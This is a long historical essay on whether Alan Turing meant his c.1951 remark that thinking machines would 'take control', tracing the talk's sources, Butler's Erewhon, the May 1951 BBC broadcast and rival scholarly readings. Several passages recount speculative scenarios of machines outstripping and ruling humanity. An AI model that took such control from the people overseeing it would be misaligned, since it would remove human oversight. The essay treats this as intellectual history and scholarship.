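# Was Alan Turing serious when he said in 1951 that machines would take control?

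## What did Turing say, and on what occasion?

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician whose 1936 paper on computable numbers set out the idea behind the modern computer, that one machine can do the work of any other calculating machine if given the right programme. He broke German naval codes during the Second World War, and in 1948 he moved to the University of Manchester, where engineers had just built the first working electronic stored-programme computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he contended that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain.

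Around 1951 Turing gave a short talk in Manchester called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". In its last sentence he said that if people built thinking machines, then at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Some scholars take this remark as a joke mocking people who feared machines. Others take it as satire with a serious point, and many writers on the risks of AI quote it as a sincere warning.

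### The '51 Society

Turing gave the talk to the '51 Society. According to Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, the standard edition of Turing's main writings, this was a radio discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced at its Manchester studio. Each week a guest gave a presentation and a panel then discussed it. The regular panellists included Max Newman, the professor of mathematics who had invited Turing to Manchester; the philosopher Michael Polanyi; and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing and Newman at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. If they were on the panel that week, Turing made his remark about intellectuals who feared for their jobs to other intellectuals, at least two of whom knew him well. Copeland's account of the programme rests on an interview with Hilton in June 2001, half a century later.

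Nobody has established the date of the talk. The catalogue at King's College, Cambridge, which holds Turing's papers, lists *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) as "c. 1951". The programme was named after the year it first aired, so the talk can hardly be earlier than 1951, but the series ran for years and it could be somewhat later.

It is also unclear whether the talk was ever broadcast. Copeland treats it as a radio presentation but gives no air date. The King's archivists call it a lecture. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, counts two broadcasts, one in 1951 and one in January 1952, and lists the Manchester talk separately as "another 1951 lecture". Turing's mother, Sara Turing, described the same two broadcasts in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her biography of him, and called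 the one of 15 May 1951 his first. If she was right, any broadcast of the Manchester talk came later.

No BBC listing for Turing's instalment has been found yet. This is only weak evidence against a broadcast, because the series' records are incomplete. No transcript has been found in the BBC's archives even for a later instalment, *National Superiority and Inferiority* (1958), whose catalogue entry gives a transmission date, a producer and a running time of 45 minutes.

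### The typescripts and the printed versions

The wording of the talk is better established. King's College holds two versions in one envelope, with pages numbered 1–10 and 96–101, and a second entry for *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* covers a further typescript of six sheets. Sara Turing published the talk in 1959 in the first edition of her biography, *Alan M. Turing*, though Copeland notes that she introduced some errors. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed a version in 1996. Copeland published his own edition in 1999 and reprinted it in the 2004 volume, working from a copy marked "Typist's Typescript".

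The 1996 and 2004 texts differ at one point in the closing paragraph, where Turing explains why intellectuals would still have work once machines could think. The difference doesn't affect the remark about control. In the 2004 text, intellectuals would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", which Turing then explains as keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. The 1996 text lacks the words about understanding the machines. Copeland explains in a note that someone wrote them by hand on the typist's copy and marked them in the margin as "Inserted from Turing's Typescript", so they are very probably Turing's own words, which the typist left out. They make the passage both funnier and bleaker, because the intellectuals are left trying to understand machines that have surpassed them.

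### The argument before the last paragraph

In the talk, Turing questions the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you", and most of what he says has nothing to do with machines taking over. He says people accept the claim because the machines they know do one narrow job over and over. He argues that a mathematical logician cannot accept it for that reason, since logicians have shown that a machine could in theory check formal proofs, which is already close to thinking.

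He then takes up a harder objection, that by Gödel's theorem, or an argument like it, any such machine will meet cases where it gives no answer although a mathematician could find one. Turing replies that this comparison requires the machine never to be wrong. Mathematicians do make mistakes, and he thinks they must if they are sometimes to hit on an entirely new method. The objection loses its force if machines are allowed to make mistakes too. He contends that people can build machines that "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely", including its mistakes.

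Turing proposes to start with a comparatively simple machine and teach it by letting it learn from experience. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" he had called such a learner a child machine. It would communicate by typewriter and spend its time on chess, Go and perhaps bridge, since, as Turing says, it has no hands or feet and no desire to smoke. A schoolmaster who knows nothing of its inner workings would educate it. The mechanic who built it could repair it or set it back to an earlier state, but could take no part in the lessons. This rule is meant to stop him from arranging the lessons so that they simply assemble a machine he had planned in advance. Turing calls that cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

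He is fairly specific about the workings:

- The machine keeps a chronological memory of every statement made to it or by it and every move it has played, together with "indexes of experiences" for looking things up. Faced with a choice, it finds similar situations in the indexes, checks how its earlier choices turned out, and decides accordingly.
- The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine comes to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they have gone along with one key or the other, so that a show of anger does the work of the cane.
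- A tape of random 0s and 1s feeds into the machine's choices, so that its education does not wholly determine its behaviour. An experimenter could also fake some of the digits. If he dictated ten of them, about one machine in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) would make the same ten choices by luck and develop as far.

Turing joked in these passages, but he was also describing a design. He expected his listeners to smile at the cane and to take the keys and the indexes as real proposals.

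### The last paragraph, step by step

At the start of the final paragraph, Turing asks his audience to assume, "for the sake of argument", that these machines are "a genuine possibility", and to look at the consequences of building them. Everything after that, including the remark about machines taking control, depends on this assumption. He had just spent the whole talk arguing that the assumption is true, so "for the sake of argument" is better read as a courtesy to skeptics than as a sign that he was unsure himself.

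The first consequence Turing names is that building the machines would meet with great opposition, unless religious toleration has advanced greatly since the days of Galileo. The comparison casts the builders of thinking machines as Galileo and their critics as the Inquisition, which fits the word "heretical" in the title.

Turing next turns to the intellectuals, who would be "afraid of being put out of a job". He says they are probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in keeping up with the machines. But they would still fall further behind, since machine thinking, once started, would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

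He gives two reasons why the machines would keep their lead. They would not die, so what they learned would not be lost. They could also talk to one another "to sharpen their wits", which would let them improve without human teachers. He concludes that the machines would "therefore" take control.

Turing's "therefore" is not justified. He has argued that the machines would be cleverer than people, would last longer and would go on improving, but none of this implies that they would rule. He does not say that they would want to, although he has just described a machine with trained likes and dislikes and could have built on that. He also does not say what they would control, or whether they would gain control by force, by trickery, or because people found it convenient to hand over one decision after another. His only help on these points is the reference to Butler, and only listeners who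 knew *Erewhon* could supply a motive or a mechanism from the novel.

By "we should have to expect", Turing meant "we would have to expect", though a modern reader can mistake the phrase for advice. In the British English of his generation, "should" was the ordinary conditional after "I" and "we", where most speakers now use "would". With other subjects, the same paragraph uses "would", as in "there would be great opposition" and "there would be plenty to do". Turing did use "should" for recommendations elsewhere in the talk, as when he says that each machine should be supplied with a random tape, but there he is specifying a design, whereas in the remark he is drawing a consequence.

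At least one of Turing's contemporaries also took his "should" to mean "would." In a BBC talk in May 1951, Turing imagined machines that think better than people and asked, "then where should we be?" Jones (2004) records in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that Martin Armstrong, who disliked the talk's main idea, gave the question as "where would we be?" in his review for the BBC's weekly *The Listener*.

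### The May broadcast

That BBC talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", is a separate work, though the two are easily confused. It was broadcast on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow network, on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. It was the third of five talks by British computing pioneers, each about 20 minutes long. Jones puts the audience for a typical Third Programme broadcast in 1949 at around 90,000. No recording survives, but the BBC's transcript and Turing's own script do.

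The other speakers mostly tried to calm the public, and Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, finds repeated assurances in the series that listeners should not credit computers with intelligence of their own. Douglas Hartree, who spoke first, said that the machine follows its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing disagreed. He argued that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, a large enough computer with the right programme could imitate it. He guessed that this would need at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester computer. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would struggle to tell it from a man.

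Turing turned to what such machines might mean for people only near the end, while discussing "irrational arguments", the reasons people have for simply disliking the idea. He said a thinking machine might outthink its makers. Even if people could keep it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". He added that the pig or the rat might in theory supersede humanity too, but nobody worries about this because people have lived with pigs and rats for so long without the animals getting much cleverer. "But this new danger is much closer," he said. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and certainly something that "can give us anxiety".

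Turing noted that speakers on this subject usually finished with "a grain of comfort", claiming that no machine could ever imitate some human trait, such as writing good English or smoking a pipe. "I cannot offer any such comfort," he said, because he believed that no such bounds could be set. He did not call for anyone to stop trying to build a thinking machine, and he closed by saying that the attempt would help people find out how they themselves think.

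Turing gave the two talks at about the same time, and in both he expected that machines could overtake people, but he worded them differently. In May he spoke of danger, humiliation and anxiety, and mentioned control only to say that people would feel humbled even if they kept it. In the Manchester talk he said outright that the machines would take control, but he did not call that prospect a danger, a humiliation or a cause for anxiety.

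### Three questions in one

"Was he serious?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

Asking whether Turing was serious can mean asking whether he believed what he said. Taken literally, his remark is a forecast of what would happen if people built thinking machines, with no verdict on whether that would be good. Turing plainly believed that machines could come to think. It is harder to say whether he believed that machines that outstripped people would go on to control them, because he gave no argument for that last step.

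Asking whether Turing was serious can also mean asking whether he thought the outcome would be bad. To warn of an outcome is to predict it, judge it bad, and think that people should prevent it or prepare for it. The Manchester paragraph contains no such judgement. If anything, the phrase "our feeble powers" suggests that Turing was not greatly attached to human supremacy. He came closer to a warning in the May broadcast, when he spoke of a "danger", but he was describing why people find the idea unpleasant, and how far he shared that feeling is debatable.

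Or the question may be about tone. Turing may have been joking, either as satire, which uses humour to criticise a target, or with no further point. But a joking tone would not settle either of the other questions, because a person can laugh at something he fully expects to happen, or at other people's fear of it without thinking them wrong about the facts.

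## What does the reference to Butler's Erewhon imply?

Samuel Butler (1835–1902), the English novelist Turing cites in the remark, first wrote about machines taking control nine years before *Erewhon* appeared. He had emigrated to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep, and read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* there soon after it came out. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the pen name Cellarius. Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints it with his other colonial journalism.

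In the letter Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, all descended from the lever. He argued that people keep and improve the useful machines, so human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Because machines were changing far faster than any animal, he asked what would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would be well looked after because the machines would depend on them for feeding and repairs. Butler then called on his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, it would prove they were already slaves. He ended by presenting the subject to the local Philosophical Society as a gift.

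Two years later, Butler argued against himself in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "tipsy night-thoughts"), which the *Press* printed on 29 July 1865. Posing as a man writing over a glass of hot whisky and water, he said that a "previous correspondent" had been wrong to treat machines as creatures and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind". He now described a machine as an extra limb. The first monkey to carry a stick added to its own body, and people have done the same with every invention since. If machines are parts of people in this sense, they cannot take control of them.

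### The Book of the Machines

Butler used both ideas in *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator crosses a mountain range and finds a country whose people have given up all complicated machinery. An antiquary gives him the treatise that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines", and his translation of it takes up most of chapters 23 to 25. Butler therefore attributes the argument to an imaginary Erewhonian author and presents it through the narrator, who often finds that author too obscure to translate.

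The Erewhonian author begins by arguing that machines' lack of much consciousness now offers "no security" that they will not have more later, since nobody looking at the hot, lifeless young earth would have guessed that conscious beings would one day live on it. He says he fears machines because of "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", not because of what they are now. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, whereas machines have made their great strides in the last thousand, and he sees no prospect of human minds or bodies improving at anything like that rate.

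He then answers objections. Some people say that machines cannot breed. He replies that red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee, yet everyone agrees that clover has a reproductive system, and people may do for machines what the bee does for clover. Others say that a steam engine has no will of its own. He answers that the engine driver doesn't have much of one either, since he stops where his masters have told him to, and obeys them because they give him food and warmth.

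The objection most relevant to Turing's remark is that man must always remain the master, because people build machines to serve them and scrap any that fail to. "This is all very well," the Erewhonian author replies, but "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He argues that people already cannot live without machines, and that the human race would die out in six weeks if it lost every tool and the knowledge of how to make more. He adds that people spend their lives tending machines, and suspects that those who do, such as stokers, colliers and coal merchants, now outnumber those who look after human beings.

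People also cannot opt out, because they compete with one another. A man who fails to use and improve the best machines falls behind those who do, and he will be "uncomfortable in a variety of ways, and perhaps die". Butler sometimes has the Erewhonian author write as if the machines were scheming, but this part of the argument doesn't require them to scheme or even to be intelligent. Each person acts in their own interest, and together they build a society that cannot run without machines, which they dare not stop improving.

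The machines in Erewhon do not revolt. The author reports that some Erewhonians are content with the prospect of machine rule. They think that machines will treat people as kindly as people treat their dogs and horses, and that the bondage will come "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", without a clash of desires that could lead to a fight. He despises them for putting up with it, but he does not dispute their account of how it would happen. The only "rebellion" he mentions is a human one against the machines, and he wants it to start soon.

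The Erewhonians took his advice and fought a long civil war over it that, the narrator hears, halved the population. They destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they chose after arguing for years over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen used. One writer had unsuccessfully opposed the destruction, using the theory from Butler's 1865 letter that machines are limbs.

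### What "in the way that is mentioned" refers to

Machines never take control in *Erewhon*, where they are kept in a museum. Turing said that they would take control "in the way that is mentioned" in the novel, and "mentioned" is accurate, because the takeover appears there only as a forecast, and the people who read it made sure that it never came true. In Butler's chapters, machines are in control when people have arranged their lives around them and can no longer do otherwise. Someone who reads Turing's remark without the *Erewhon* clause will probably picture an uprising instead.

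Turing's argument doesn't explain why machines that outthink people would also rule them. Read this way, the reference supplies part of the reason, which is that people would depend on the machines too heavily to refuse them anything.

Butler's scenario doesn't match Turing's perfectly. Turing's machines get ahead by thinking and by talking to one another, and he expected this to happen quickly once it had begun. Butler's machines need not think at all, and the contented Erewhonians put the change at least ten thousand years off. The two are closer on some details. The Erewhonian author points to calculating engines that "never drop a figure", imagines machines with "a speech as intricate as our own", and doubts that it would ever be safe to trust "the moral sense of any machine". Turing's reference is only a few words at the end of a talk, too little to tell whether he had all of this in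 mind or only the general idea that machines might one day have the upper hand.

### Does citing a satire make the remark a joke?

The reference to *Erewhon* might suggest that Turing was joking, since the book is a satire and its machine chapters are funny. The narrator makes fun of the Erewhonians for acting on the treatise, calling them "easily led by the nose" and saying that they "cut their throats in the matter of machinery". Such passages can be read as ridiculing people who are afraid of machines, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2015) has described Turing as following Butler in this.

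Some reviewers took the machine chapters of Erewhon as an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. In his preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler regretted this reading and said that "nothing could be further from my intention". He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that he had aimed them at a particular book, which he would not name.

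Samuel Butler had already named the book privately, in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. It was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity through comparisons with the natural world. The same letter is the best evidence for a purely comic reading of the chapters on machines. In it, Butler calls the theory that machines will supplant people "obviously absurd". He says that he first worked it out "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning", and put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim look plausible. In a letter of 30 May, he assured Darwin that the new preface would set him straight about "having intended no villainy by the machines".

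If Butler is to be believed, he was mocking bad reasoning, and the people in the novel who fear machinery look silly mainly because they fall for it. That makes it harder to call him a prophet. But he admired Darwin and feared he had offended him, which gave him a reason to play the chapters down. He also later took some of the ideas behind them more seriously. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he recalled asking himself whether life might be only a very intricate mechanism and, if so, why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living. In the preface to the 1901 edition of *Erewhon*, he wrote that the idea of machines as limbs had led him to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed "to be quite sound". So he went on to build on the side of the debate in which machines do not take over.

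Turing could have cited the chapters seriously even if Butler had not meant them seriously. People who compare a revolution to *Animal Farm* are seldom joking, though the book is a satire. When Butler called the theory absurd, his chief example of an advanced machine was the steam engine. Turing, by contrast, had programmed an electronic computer and did not find the idea of a thinking machine absurd.

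### What the book meant to Turing

Turing knew *Erewhon* well. In the biography she wrote after his death, his mother said that in his late teens he had "a particular fondness" for it and for Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers*. She guessed that *Erewhon* "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". Her pairing of the two books suggests that he enjoyed *Erewhon* at least partly as comedy.

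Turing's own citation of the book in print is firmer evidence. The short bibliography of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", his 1950 paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*, lists the three chapters of "The Book of the Machines" alongside work by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alonzo Church. The entry shows that he had these chapters in mind a year or so before the Manchester talk and thought them worth philosophers' attention, though it doesn't prove that he read Butler solemnly, since the paper has plenty of jokes.

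By then Turing also had a friend who was an expert on Butler. He met P. N. Furbank, whom he later made his literary executor, at the end of the summer of 1948, and Cambridge University Press published Furbank's study of Butler the same year. *Butler Approached* (1948), a review in The Spectator, called the study "acute and subtle". Furbank took Butler's speculation about machines seriously as philosophy. If no line divides living things from mechanisms, then either everything has a mind or nothing does. Butler chose the first, and Furbank explained the choice by saying that "we might as well plump for all mind". It would be surprising if Furbank and Turing had never discussed this, but that is only a guess.

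A private letter that Turing wrote in about June 1951 to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer, may also echo Butler. Gonçalves (2024) prints part of it in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. Turing tells her that nobody will make a man by programming a computer, and that the result will "just be another species of the thinking genus". The Erewhonian author also sorts machines into genera and species. The terms are common enough that the likeness could be an accident. But Turing was answering a colleague's technical question, with no audience to amuse, and he still described machines as a species.

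### How his contemporaries used it

Other people cited *Erewhon* in serious arguments about computers at the time, one of them in reply to Turing. In June 1949 *The Times* quoted Turing as saying that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect "on equal terms". Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, wrote to the newspaper to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He wrote that even dialectical materialists would feel obliged to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines". The comparison is a little sarcastic, but Trethowan was serious, and he went on to ask how far the country's rulers might come to share Turing's opinions. The Erewhonian author in Butler's book worries much more about dependence on machines than about attack by them, so "hostility" is not quite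 Butler's idea.

Turing very likely saw Trethowan's letter about him in *The Times*. About two years later, he mentioned religious intolerance and *Erewhon* together at the end of the Manchester talk. He may have been responding to Trethowan's comparison, accepting the monk's picture of the future without being frightened by it. Nothing proves this, and Turing had known the book since his youth, so he could have cited it without any prompting.

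Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, opened *Computers and Automata* (1953), his survey of thinking machines, with the same novel. He called *Erewhon* "a most engaging social satire" and its machine chapters "a witty parody" of Darwin, a reading that Butler had tried to correct. On rereading "The Book of the Machines", however, Shannon found it "disturbingly prophetic", because computers were taking over the functions of animals and people to a far greater degree than Butler had envisaged. He was talking about what machines could do, and did not say that he expected them to rule. Still, he treated the chapters as both parody and prophecy, and there is no reason to think that Turing would have found the two incompatible.

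Turing must have expected some of his listeners to know *Erewhon* and to smile when he named it, so he probably meant the line to be amusing, but that doesn't settle whether he believed it. The reference doesn't make the remark a warning either, because Turing repeated the Erewhonian author's forecast without his demand that his countrymen destroy their machines while they still could.

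## Was he joking, warning or provoking?

The "heretical theory" in the title of Turing's Manchester talk is that machines can think. The orthodoxy it contradicts is the slogan he opens with, "You cannot make a machine to think for you", and Copeland identifies the same target in his introduction to the talk. Turing brings in machines taking control only at the end, as something that would follow if he were right, so someone who knows only the last sentence could easily mistake that for the heresy.

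Turing had already joked about being a heretic in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper considers the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that an omnipotent God could surely give a soul to an elephant or a machine if He saw fit. In a footnote he added, "Possibly this view is heretical," and cited Thomas Aquinas, who held that God cannot make a man without a soul.

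In the same reply, Turing recalled that people in Galileo's time had thought two verses of the Bible enough to refute Copernicus. He said the argument looks futile now but "made a quite different impression" before anyone had the knowledge to answer it. The comparison with Galileo in the Manchester talk therefore suggests that opposition to thinking machines will look just as futile once people have built some. It also places these machines among the discoveries that deprived humanity of its special position. Gonçalves draws this parallel by comparing Turing's attempt to detach "thinking" from the human species with the way people once detached the "universe" from the Earth.

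Turing's comparison of himself to Galileo is a comic exaggeration, since nobody was going to put him on trial for his views on computers. Still, people who make that comparison generally believe their own theory. Turing could have been serious about his theory that machines can think and still have been joking when he said they would take control.

### The playful reading

Copeland makes the most dismissive comment on the remark in *The Essential Turing*, where he calls its vision of the future "now hackneyed" and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, takes this to mean that Turing's words were childish comedy. That reading is probably unfair to Copeland, who was judging how the idea looked in 2004, after half a century of robot films. His "now" implies that the idea was fresher in 1951, and he does not say here whether Turing believed it.

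In *Mocking AI Panic*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Proudfoot (2015) says that Turing met "AI panic" with "gentle mockery", though his humour had "a serious edge". She quotes examples of this panic from newspapers of the mid-1940s, which expected "the controlled monster" to become "the monster in control" and to reduce people to "degenerate serfs". When Turing said a few years later that machines would "take control", he may have been borrowing a phrase that his audience had read in the papers. This is a better reason to hear mockery in the remark than his mention of *Erewhon*. As for the serious edge, Proudfoot notes that Turing seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race.

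Proudfoot goes further in *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog. She calls Turing "a voice of sanity" who satirised both the people who feared intelligent computers and those who expected wonders from them. In her view, many of those who now warn about AI resemble the people he was laughing at.

In both pieces, however, she joins words from different talks. In 2015 she quotes Turing's "next millennium" estimate from the May broadcast and goes straight on to the Manchester remark with "And then, he said". She also presents his comparison with the pig and the rat as a dry answer to the press protests over his interview with *The Times*, although he gave the interview in 1949 and made the comparison in 1951.

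This matters more in the Oxford University Press post, because Proudfoot's argument depends on it. She writes that Turing signalled that his words were ironic by citing *Erewhon*, then quotes his sentence about the pig and the rat. But that sentence is from the May broadcast, in which he did not mention Butler. He brought up the animals to show how much closer the danger from machines was, not to make the fear look silly, and her quotation stops before that comparison. She also reports that he called the prospect "remote", leaving out "but not astronomically remote", which she had included in 2015.

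She also argues that thinking machines are still too far off to plan for. That argument is out of date, because large language models can now pass the Turing test by being mistaken for humans in typed conversation, as Gonçalves (2025) notes in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*.

Without the spliced quotations, the playful reading rests mostly on what kind of man Turing was.

### What his friends remembered

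Turing was funny, and Copeland, in *Summing up Alan Turing*, puts humour first among the three words he would choose to describe him. Robin Gandy, a logician and close friend, recalled Turing reading passages of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" aloud to him, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gandy was describing that paper, so his story is not evidence of how Turing delivered the Manchester talk. Although Turing giggled over the paper, Gandy also said that he had written it as "propaganda", because he wanted philosophers and scientists "to take seriously" the fact that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour.

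Denis Williams, who knew Turing at King's College, gave a similar account in Sara Turing's biography. He said that Turing enjoyed elaborating fantastic projects "in mock-serious detail", such as a scheme for faking prehistoric cave paintings, and that he liked to bring an over-serious discussion down to earth. Yet it was essential to him that "everything should ring true". "With him jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled," Williams wrote. This description fits the remark equally well as a mock-serious fantasy or as an earnest claim with a joke attached. But it does suggest that Turing could mean something even when he said it amusingly.

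At a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's 1950 paper, Sarah Dillon, a professor of English, said that Turing "was kidding quite a lot of the time". Ball, who describes the meeting in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, agrees and thinks this is why the paper is often inconsistent.

Gonçalves argues instead that Turing used irony as a method, and that the odd features of the paper are replies to particular critics. For example, Turing had been happy to test machines with chess, but switched to conversation after Michael Polanyi and Geoffrey Jefferson, Manchester's professor of neurosurgery, objected that mastery of language was what mattered. On this reading, the paper's strange opening game, in which a man tries to pass for a woman, is also a reply to Jefferson, who had argued that a mechanical tortoise could never fool a real one for long because it had no sex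 hormones. If Gonçalves is right, Turing's jokes were usually aimed at someone in particular.

### What Turing had been saying since 1947

By the time of the Manchester talk, Turing had been making similar statements to different audiences for about four years. On 20 February 1947 he lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with it into "masters", who would plan its programmes, and "servants", who would feed it cards. In time, he said, the calculator would "take over the functions both of masters and of servants". It could replace the masters because once a technique became routine, someone could write a programme for the machine to carry it out alone.

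Turing thought the masters might resist. They would "surround the whole of their work with mystery" and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called such a reaction "a very real danger".

He probably had particular people in mind. Three months earlier the laboratory's director, Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, had assured readers of *The Times* that the new machines would "in no way replace thought" and would increase the need for it. Hodges, in his 1983 biography of Turing, connects the gibberish with Darwin's letter and calls the insult "not the most tactful policy". When Turing promised in Manchester that intellectuals would have "plenty to do", he may have been twisting Darwin's reassurance to mean that the machines would increase the need for thought because people would be struggling to keep up with them.

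In his 1948 report for the same laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery", Turing listed five objections to the idea. The first was people's unwillingness to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals. He said this was as common among intellectuals as among anyone else, since "they have more to lose". The second was the religious belief that trying to build such machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence". He called both objections "purely emotional" and said they did not really need refuting, though building the machines would probably have some effect on them.

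He also wrote that those who admit such rivals are possible all agree that it would be "very disagreeable". Turing was one of those people, so if he meant this literally, it was his view too. This is the closest he came before 1951 to calling the prospect bad, but he said it in passing, while dismissing other people's feelings about it.

In June 1949 Jefferson said in a public lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing told *The Times* that he did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets, though the comparison was perhaps a little unfair because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another ...". Two weeks later, the *British Medical Journal* commented in an editorial, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". So about two years before the Manchester talk, people were already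 wondering whether Turing was serious. Max Newman tried to calm things down by writing to the journal that the most promising work for machines lay within mathematics. Turing still returned to sonnets in his 1950 paper, where he printed an imaginary oral examination in which a machine defends its choice of words in one.

In the same paper, Turing replied to what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we must hope they cannot. He said that people like to believe Man is necessarily superior, because then there is no danger of his "losing his commanding position", and that this feeling is probably strongest in intellectuals. He thought the argument too weak to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate," he wrote, and suggested looking for it in "the transmigration of souls". The joke seems to be that anyone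 who cannot bear to see machines get ahead might hope to come back as one. But offering consolation implies that something has been lost, and Turing did not answer that humans would keep their commanding position.

In that paper he also gave a reason to expect rapid progress. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. If the pile is small, the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it can grow until it destroys the whole pile. Turing asked whether machines could behave in the same way. Hodges, on *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, thinks Turing envisaged that machine intelligence could take off once it reached a "critical mass". In Manchester, Turing expected machines to outstrip people soon after they began to think, and the comparison suggests he had at least a rough idea of how this might happen.

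He was less consistent about when it would begin. In 1950 he predicted that computers would do well in his test in about fifty years, but the standard he set was modest. An average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. In a radio discussion in January 1952 he put success in the test "at least 100 years" away. Proudfoot cites this figure in support of her reading, and it does suggest that Turing was not warning of anything imminent. But he could have been serious about something a century away, so the figure isn't evidence that he was joking.

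### Satire aimed at intellectuals

Gonçalves's 2023 paper offers the fullest alternative to the playful reading. He accepts that Turing's words about machines taking control are humorous but calls them satire, or irony with a point. He argues that the main targets were intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. He finds the same argument in Turing's statements every year from 1947 to 1951, and thinks the "masters" of the 1947 lecture are the same people as the frightened intellectuals of the Manchester talk.

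Gonçalves goes further and says that Turing was hopeful. Each child machine would learn from its own experience, and individual people rather than governments or large companies would teach it. As these machines improved, they would turn intellectual work into "mechanical" work and intellectuals into ordinary people, and so "help distribute power in society". Gonçalves calls this a utopia.

He develops the reading partly against Hodges, in whose biography he finds three different Turings:

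- One is "a sort of scientific Shelley", a phrase that Jefferson used in a letter to Turing's mother after his death. Hodges thought it apt, and Gonçalves takes it to mean a radical and utopian thinker like the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley.
- Another is a childlike genius whose radical side was "muted by the grin-and-bear-it English sense of humour".
- The last is a Frankenstein, after the scientist in the novel by Shelley's wife, Mary. Hodges saw in Turing "the proud irresponsibility of pure science".

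Gonçalves thinks that the first portrait is the true one and that later writers have neglected it. But Hodges interviewed many people who knew Turing, and they may have disagreed because Turing was not the same with everyone.

Gonçalves has good evidence that intellectuals were Turing's target. Turing singled them out in 1947, 1948, 1950 and 1951, and each time he suggested that they had their own positions to protect. This also explains why he spent more of the last paragraph of the Manchester talk on intellectuals' jobs than on the rule of machines.

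The evidence that Turing hoped for shared power is much weaker, because he never said that thinking machines would spread power among people. Gonçalves infers this hope from the way Turing wanted machines to learn, and from Newman's recollection that Turing imagined owners proudly repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning, as parents do. Gonçalves also cites a line in the 1950 paper about "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams", but that line is about machines that modify their own programmes, not society. He says Turing saw the real danger as machines displacing the lower classes of workers and not the higher ones, but the danger Turing named in 1947 was narrower, that the masters would obstruct the machines to save their own jobs.

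The hopeful reading also fits badly with the remark itself. If machines took control, power would not spread among people, because they would all lose it. The reading fits no better with the May broadcast, where Turing speaks of "danger" and "anxiety" and says people would feel humbled "as a species". Gonçalves replies that Turing welcomed a humiliating lesson less for the whole human race than for chauvinists of all kinds, especially dominant intellectuals. That may be so, but Turing does not mention intellectuals in that passage.

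Gonçalves has kept the claim in his later work, though he has sometimes softened it. *The Turing Test Argument*, a book-length version of his case, repeats that Turing hoped machines would surpass self-protecting intellectuals. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) says only that Turing's suspicion of machines "under the control of a few" may have helped to motivate the idea of child machines. It also describes Turing's vision as "in part a warning" against humanity's over-dominant place in nature, which is nearly the reverse of a warning against machines.

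Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the satire reading. Bardi (2025), in *From Experiment to Simulation*, rejects attempts to place Turing in a continuous scientific tradition going back to Galileo. Gonçalves has made one such attempt, but that dispute is about the imitation game, not irony.

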